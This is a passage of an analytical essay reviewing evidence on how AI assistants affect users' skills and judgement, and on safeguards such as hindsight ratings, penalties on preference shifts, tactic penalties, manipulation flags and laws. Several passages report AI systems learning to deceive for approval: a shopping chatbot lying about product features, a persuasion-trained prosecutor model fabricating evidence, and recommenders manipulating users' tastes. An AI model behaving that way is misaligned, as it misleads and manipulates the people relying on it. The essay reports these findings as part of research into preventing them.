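Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had some mathematics students practise with AI, then tested all the students without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

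KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. The tutor seems to have avoided the harm, though solving more practice problems brought no measurable gain in learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch".

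These students were still learning the material, so the chatbot probably kept them from gaining a skill rather than taking away one they had. Either way, a student who needs the skill later may not have it. But the trial doesn't show what happens to practised adults, who have already learned to do what the assistant now does for them.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that come closer to answering this question, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Two trials used fractions and one used reading comprehension, and each took about 15 minutes.

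| Trial | People analysed | Solved without help (AI group / control group) | Skipped (AI group / control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second trial.

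The result of the first trial is probably exaggerated. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve opening problems. People with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group, but only 120 of 163 in the control group, which had lost its weakest members. In the second trial, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the assistant appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solved problems was 6 points, down from 17 in the first trial.

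Roughly half of the gap in each trial may come from people giving up on problems rather than getting them wrong. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71% in the first trial and the control group about 83%. In the second trial it was about 79% and 83%, and in the reading trial about 83% and 90%. This comparison is rough, since people may skip the problems they would have got wrong. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Participants earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, so those who had just lost access to the AI had little reason to persist. People might try harder in an exam or at work.

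In the second trial, the researchers asked participants how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly took its answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The groups had performed similarly on the opening test, but it had only three easy fraction problems, which are a crude measure of skill and motivation. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not be why those who asked for them did better than those who took answers.

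The trials don't show how long the effect lasts, because the test followed immediately. It might disappear after a night's sleep or grow with daily use. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui that found lasting effects on undergraduates after coursework with ChatGPT. They say small samples limit two other studies, one by Kosmyna and colleagues on essay writing and one by Shen and Tamkin.

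Results from ordinary courses are even harder to interpret. In pilot data from *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to AI, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. The samples were also too small to compare students who used AI in different ways.

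### Experienced doctors and a polyp detector

Lost skill in experts would be stronger evidence for the argument from dependence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for it in 19 doctors, averaging nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish clinics (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months after its introduction with those from the three months before.

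The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In examinations without the software, this share fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this drop was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

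This was a before-and-after study with no comparison clinics, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference. They also note that the two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had made their earlier rates unusually high.

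Doctors who used the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without help before it arrived. This is puzzling, because such software had raised detection by about eight percentage points in earlier randomised trials. The doctors may have lost skill that the software only partly made up for, or a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without the software. The researchers favour the first explanation. They suggest that the earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because the doctors working without it had already lost skill from using it.

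If the doctors did get worse, they may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill. The researchers mention one experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used such software, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A missed adenoma harms the patient in either case, but inattention is easier to reverse than lost skill.

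### Do people notice?

People who notice that an assistant is misleading them can use it differently or stop, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated affirming replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They were also about 13% more willing to return to the affirming adviser. They trusted it more, and often described it as objective, fair or honest.

Telling people that advice came from an AI didn't make it less influential. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but the replies changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Making the reply's tone warmer or more mechanical had no detectable effect on this influence, so a colder style would probably not protect users' judgement.

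Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up from real users more often than average. So did conversations with signs of actual reality distortion, presumably because those users thought they had learned something. Conversations with signs of actual action distortion got a thumbs-up less often than average, since those signs often included regret. People seem able to notice when a message has damaged a friendship, but not when a belief that still makes sense to them is false.

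These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious replies. To see whether training would reward disempowering replies, the researchers tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't much change the share of disempowering ones, whereas users' own ratings would suggest an increase.

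According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned, including the high achievers. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth. Students may mistake solving a problem with an assistant for knowing how to solve it, and not notice the difference until the exam.

### How far the causal evidence reaches

Randomised experiments give fairly good evidence that AI replies can change beliefs for the worse. The experiments with imagined quarrels show this if one accepts the forum's verdicts, and the experiment in which a model argued for conspiracy theories shows it more directly. But similar conversations have also weakened false beliefs, and in another experiment a sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate on average. The direction of the effect depends on what the assistant does and what the person already believed.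 Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions with American adults, although the reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months.

The evidence about poorer decisions is weaker. It is mainly that people were less willing to apologise after one conversation, which is a mistake only when an apology is due. The regretted messages in the Claude data are real decisions with bad results, but there is no comparison group, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves. Two longer randomised trials cited by Sharma and colleagues, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues, found no lasting benefit to users' well-being. This is not evidence of harm, but it does count against the idea that people's lives improve as they follow more of an assistant's advice.

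The Turkish trial and the experiments by Liu and colleagues provide causal evidence that using AI lowered later unaided performance, in school students and in adults recruited online. Participants used AI for between fifteen minutes and four school sessions. Part of the effect in adults was that they were less willing to try. The colonoscopy study suggests that experts' unaided performance could also decline over three months, but it can't establish the cause.

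These ability tests also measured something narrower than judgement. A person who has become slower at fractions may still recognise a bad argument or a flattering reply. The assistants in the fraction trials gave correct answers, and the polyp detector was not designed to please anyone, so the harm in these cases came from convenience, not selection for approval. The experiments on flattery didn't test ability.

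The fifth premise of the argument, that repeated exposure to outputs optimised for approval changes people's judgement, therefore remains untested in the form that matters most. To test it, researchers would need to assign people to a flattering or a candid assistant for months, then ask both groups to assess unfamiliar arguments on their own. They would also need to vary how often people received complete answers, because people who let a flattering assistant do all the work might get out of practice even if they ignored its compliments.

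## Safeguards and how well they work

Researchers and lawmakers have already proposed safeguards, although nobody has tested whether a flattering assistant weakens people's judgement over months. Some would change what training rewards. Others would correct a system's replies, help users notice what is influencing them, or hold companies responsible for the results.

### Ratings given after the outcome

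The argument from optimisation concerns people who rate a reply before they know where it will lead. In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed that people who rate an assistant at the end of a conversation are partly rating their own expectations, which the assistant has just influenced. They proposed letting raters find out where a reply leads before they judge it.

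In their main test, a chatbot advises shoppers. It has a full list of each product's features, while the shopper has to ask. Suppose, with invented prices, that she needs a television with 8K resolution. Television A costs £600 and lacks it, B costs £900 and has it, and C costs £1,200 and has it too. Liang and colleagues scored the shopper's real benefit, or utility, as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase doesn't meet her requirement. If it does,

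utility = cheapest suitable price / price paid.

Buying A therefore scores −1, B scores 1 and C scores 900/1,200, or 0.75. If the chatbot falsely claims that A has 8K resolution, she will be delighted with the price and give a high rating, and training will make the lie more likely.

RLHS changes the order of events:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what follows from that decision, without relying on what the chatbot told her.
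3. The user learns the simulated result, for example that her new television lacks 8K resolution.
4. She then rates the chatbot, and the developers train it on that rating.

The simulator can make mistakes without undermining the method. Its mistakes add noise to the ratings, but the chatbot can't earn a better rating by misleading the simulator, because the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

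Liang and colleagues first trained small Llama models with simulated users on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while utility fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. They then recruited 200 people online to shop for products that met set requirements, using replies the trained chatbots had written in advance. Each participant rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome.

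| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, users liked the two chatbots about equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

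Training on hindsight ratings also reduced sycophancy, but only slightly. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.667. The hindsight version improved more on tests of made-up information, where higher scores are better, from an average of 0.44 to 0.50.

### Why delayed approval is still a proxy

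Even in this simple shop, a rating given in hindsight can miss part of what matters. Buyers in the study learned whether their purchase met the requirement, but not whether a cheaper product would have done so. A chatbot could therefore get the top rating for selling someone either television B or television C, although C would give her a utility of only 0.75. People who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase would not be rated lower for it. Showing users the complete list of features, which Liang and colleagues also tested in simulation, would solve both problems, but such a list seldom exists outside a shop.

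Other questions are much harder, such as the one the woman asked about her partner's silence. A simulator could show her relieved or lonely after leaving him, but it has no specification sheet to check his motives against. A simulation based on a guess that he was manipulative may repeat the assistant's error.

The mathematics behind RLHS also treats the user's preferences as fixed. Hindsight corrects her expectations about what would happen, but not changes in what she wants. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction offers even less protection, because an assistant that people keep talking to can also influence how they interpret the outcome.

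### Removing the reward for changing people

Recommenders raise the related worry that a system may profit by changing its users' tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalising such changes. Their training objective scores each item three times and adds up the results:

- by the user's current tastes, as an ordinary recommender would
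- by the tastes she had at the start
- by the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations.

A recommender that makes someone love outrage gets a high score on the first count and low scores on the other two.

In the simulation, long-term optimisation without the penalty earned 7.49 points of engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth about nothing (−0.08) when judged by the users' original tastes. Adding the penalty raised that value to 6.21 and cut engagement by about 30%, to 5.28. Engagement fell by about 14% when the researchers trained the systems on a model of users learned from past clicks, which is all a real company would have.

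These gains partly reflect the experiment's design. The researchers scored the recommenders on the same quantities they had trained them to maximise, and they chose simulated users whom a recommender could manipulate to raise its score. With real users, the penalty can also discourage good recommendations. If such recommendations teach someone to love opera, her tastes move away from both her original ones and those a random feed would have given her. Carroll and colleagues accepted that their method would sometimes penalise harmless changes. This is the baseline problem again, because there is no reason to treat a random feed as the right standard.

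Another approach lets people change but gives the system no credit for it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and a system could easily do harm by steering it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their objective calculates the reward for an action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action:

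credited reward = reward from the action, with the user's tastes set to their default values.

In the earlier example of the reader whose taste for outrage grew as she saw more of it, an ordinary long-term optimiser shows her outrage because that brings more clicks in total. If the designers instead calculate the reward as though her tastes had never changed, 100 outraged pieces earn credit for only 30 clicks, compared with 50 for calm news. The system therefore shows her calm news, even though it would collect more real clicks by changing her tastes.

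Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift continued, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed them a little, and accurate ones changed them faster. The earlier remedy of moving learners between environments did worse over time. It reduced drift at first but also made the recommendations more accurate, which eventually increased the drift.

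Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people encounter influences from many directions. They also describe a case where stability fails because the articles that best suit someone's present outlook will radicalise him. A recommender could then radicalise him just by accurately choosing articles that suit his outlook.

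A system trained this way can still take advantage of a change it did not seek. In the researchers' example, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing someone off the short path into a river. Under their objective, the agent takes the long way round, but it takes the short path if the person has already fallen in. Likewise, a recommender might have no incentive to make a reader angry but still show her outrage-provoking content once she is angry.

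Neither method does much to reduce ordinary flattery. A compliment can get an immediate thumbs-up without changing the user, so a path-specific objective still rewards it.

Developers can also optimise less strongly, as Armstrong proposed for choosing among possible futures. Weaker optimisation amplifies raters' taste for agreement less, but it also limits the benefits of training. In the earlier example of raters who valued accuracy more than agreement, strong optimisation cut agreement with a false belief to 16%, whereas weak optimisation would cut it only to 46%. Limiting optimisation is most useful when developers don't trust their measure and have no better one.

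### Rules and training for honest replies

Developers also write rules for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for its models, says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that an assistant shouldn't steer people towards its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as getting working code from Claude when they don't want to learn programming. These rules address agreement and dependence directly, but they work only if training makes the model follow them. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

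Most measurements of progress come from developers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5, on prompts designed to provoke them. Both models are now old, and OpenAI chose the prompts and the scoring. A low score also doesn't show that a model agrees with users when they are right.

Training can penalise a model both for giving up a correct answer and for rejecting a valid challenge. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), a model answers a question, then faces objections from a copy of itself, and loses reward for either error. A correct first answer earns full credit, and the final decision after the exchange counts for 0.4 times as much. The trained model kept its advantage against challengers not used in training. The method needs training questions with known answers, so it is a better safeguard for arithmetic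 than for personal disputes.

Another option is to look at how a reply persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. They define a manipulative output as one likely to influence people by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend the influence, so it can apply to a trained assistant. Developers could instruct models to avoid such tactics, train classifiers to detect them, or look for them in the model's internal workings.

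The researchers acknowledge that honest persuasion can also lead to harm. Sound nutritional advice may lead someone to cook a meal for a child with an allergy that nobody knew about. They add that rational and manipulative persuasion often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence and then shames a client about his body.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), reports a test of penalties on tactics. The test used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. One language model played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another played a juror who began 10% convinced of guilt. Over three rounds, the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's confidence.

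When the only other reward was a small one for correct formatting, the smaller of two prosecutor models went from raising the juror's confidence by 49 percentage points to raising it by 86. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, though nobody had told it to invent evidence.

Wei and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- Instructions that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misconduct slightly at first, but the effect faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning sometimes listed the forbidden tactics before the models used them.
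- Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them nearly perfect at spotting them, but hardly changed how many unacceptable tactics they used.
- A penalty of 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable tactic cut the number used per trial by about 55%. Combined with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, it cut the number by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger.

The penalty's drawback was that the smaller model's persuasiveness rose less, by about 27% with the penalty alone, compared with about 75% when only the juror's confidence counted.

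The size of the penalty partly explains this. A tactic yields a net gain only if it raises the juror's confidence by more than 30 percentage points. But the penalty is the same however often a tactic appears in a trial, so six inventions are penalised no more than one. This may be one reason that distortions of the evidence were harder to reduce than coercive language. The penalty also relies on a model to detect the tactics, so any that the model misses go unpenalised.

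Above all, the penalty applies to tactics and not to wrong conclusions. A model can still mislead people with true statements, as Chandra and colleagues' factual bot could. A stricter scheme would reward a model for changing someone's mind when the new conclusion was correct and penalise it when the conclusion was wrong. Models would then learn to argue well for true claims and badly for false ones, which would make persuasiveness a useful sign of truth again.

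People may already have some of this handicap. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did worst when arguing for claims they knew to be false. Language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener had little confidence in her initial answer. True claims had an advantage only when she was already confident in the right answer, so the people who most needed protection got none. The stricter scheme could help them, but only where developers know the right answers. If developers reward a popular mistake as true, the model will learn to argue for it as well as it can.

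### Warnings, flags and friction

Users can't change how a company trains its model, but an interface might help them resist the model's influence. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, telling simulated users that the model might flatter them reduced delusional spirals but didn't eliminate them. Warnings to real people have had mixed results. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments on conspiracy beliefs, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference.

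More specific warnings may work better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation. It first shows a notice that users can't skip, then labels suspect replies. Users can open a label to see the relevant words, the tactic's name and the hidden aim it might serve. In a trial, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to pursue a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the flags moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. They also considered the advice more biased and harder to act on.

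This is a large effect, but every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the comparison can't show whether the flags would also make people reject good advice from an honest one. A chatbot trained for approval has no secret goal for the interface to expose. The flags could still pick out flattery, but they might miss a biased choice of true facts.

Before the trial, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version. Most of them rarely used a panel that listed every tactic found so far, and some called the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred short labels under the replies. When the chatbot's manipulation was obvious, they saw little reason to open the explanations. For the trial, the researchers removed the panel and made the manipulation subtler.

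Another kind of safeguard makes people think before they see an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs in a study of 199 people, including one that asked them to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs did more than simple explanations to reduce how often people followed wrong suggestions. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. A company that chose its interface by user approval would probably drop the most effective version.

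This friction helps with the problem of dependence because it keeps people practising the skill they need to check the assistant. The Turkish trial, in which hints did less harm than full answers, supports this. Friction does less to stop the assistant from agreeing with users, because a woman who first writes down that her partner is manipulating her has given the assistant an opinion to support.

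Opposing arguments suit that problem better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that after an AI had persuaded people of conspiracy theories, a further conversation corrected the false beliefs. An assistant could offer the best case against the user's view before she acts on it. But both sides may sound equally good to her, and on a settled question, giving them equal space would mislead her too.

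### Laws and outside audits

Companies have little reason to adopt safeguards that users dislike, especially if their competitors don't, so some governments require them. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. In New York, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start and at least every three hours during a long conversation. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Operators there must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

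These reminders may help someone who has lost track of time or of what they are talking to. They probably do little to counter flattery, which swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments just as much when they believed it came from an AI.

Chinese rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft aimed more directly at design. It would have barred providers from aiming to replace users' social contact or make them dependent, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported how two large companies responded in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. A company can find it easier to withdraw a feature than to prove that nobody designed it to create dependence.

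The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is the main European law on ranked feeds besides the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, assess the risks their services create, and pay for an independent audit every year.

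Letting users choose their feed is a weak remedy by itself, since switching to a chronological feed did not measurably change polarisation in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

Audits could do more, but one that only checks whether users are satisfied will miss a system that satisfies them by misleading them. Reading a sample of conversations isn't enough either. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality were so rare that an auditor would need to read about 3,900 conversations at random to have a 95% chance of including one. Auditors could instead test a model with simulated users of many kinds, including vulnerable ones, and ask companies for trials in which real users answer questions with known answers.

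### Who decides what good judgement is?

All these safeguards require developers to set a standard. They have to decide which beliefs are false before training an assistant to correct them, and how much dependence is too much before training it to discourage dependence. When a user disagrees, the safeguard puts the developer's judgement ahead of the user's, which it was meant to protect.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues against a common safeguard, which is to restrict emotionally engaging AI for everyone, for example by removing expressions of empathy or refusing to discuss intimate matters. These restrictions take support away from isolated people who benefit from it, and may push them towards less regulated products. They also target single replies, but "I understand, and I am here" and a cooler reply that only lists options can do the same damage if a user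 keeps returning for either.

The other approach applies stricter rules to groups such as older people or those with a psychiatric diagnosis. Xu and colleagues object that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, and that people's vulnerability changes. Someone who copes well now may become vulnerable after a divorce or the loss of a job. Calling someone vulnerable can also become a reason to ignore what she says she needs, which was Bye and Kuhlmann's complaint about warnings against AI companionship.

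Xu and colleagues propose that systems respond to situations instead. A system would take into account the user's condition, the subject, how the relationship is developing and product features such as permanent memory. It could become more cautious during a crisis and less so afterwards, without permanently labelling the user. The researchers make a partial exception for children, because the most important risk is that a chatbot will shape what children expect from relationships, and this may never show in what they write.

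This proposal is more respectful than a list, but it moves the difficult decision into the conversation. Xu and colleagues count a request to confirm a suspicion as a sign that the system might distort someone's beliefs, and say that people in coercive relationships often face pressure on their ability to decide for themselves. The woman who asks whether her partner is manipulating her could be in either situation. The assistant should question her suspicion if he is only sulking, but doing so could help keep her with him if he is abusive. The assistant has only her account, so it has to guess about her life to protect her judgement. In both cases, it can usefully ask about specific events, say what it can't know and suggest someone else to talk to.

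Letting users choose their own settings seems to avoid the problem. They could ask for blunt criticism, hints instead of answers, or no advice about relationships. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people already seek out persuasion that serves their own aims, such as weight-management and coaching services. Users exercise epistemic autonomy by choosing such settings. The settings also accommodate differences between users that a single rule would not. For example, an autistic user who finds a warm chatbot easier to talk to than people doesn't have to justify this to a regulator.

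The weakness of this safeguard is that users have to judge what kind of help they need. Because people often mistake an affirming assistant for an objective one, some would choose flattery thinking it was honesty. Many others would never open the menu, so they would get the company's default. If the company chooses that default by seeing which one keeps people coming back, it is again selecting outputs for approval.

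A company could let users choose the tone and the amount of help, but not let them switch off accuracy. It could also let them commit to a choice in advance, as gamblers do when they ask casinos to turn them away. For example, a user might choose candid replies while she is calm and accept a day's delay before she can change the setting. This would stop a passing mood from overriding her preference, but it wouldn't help if months of agreeable replies had already shaped that preference.
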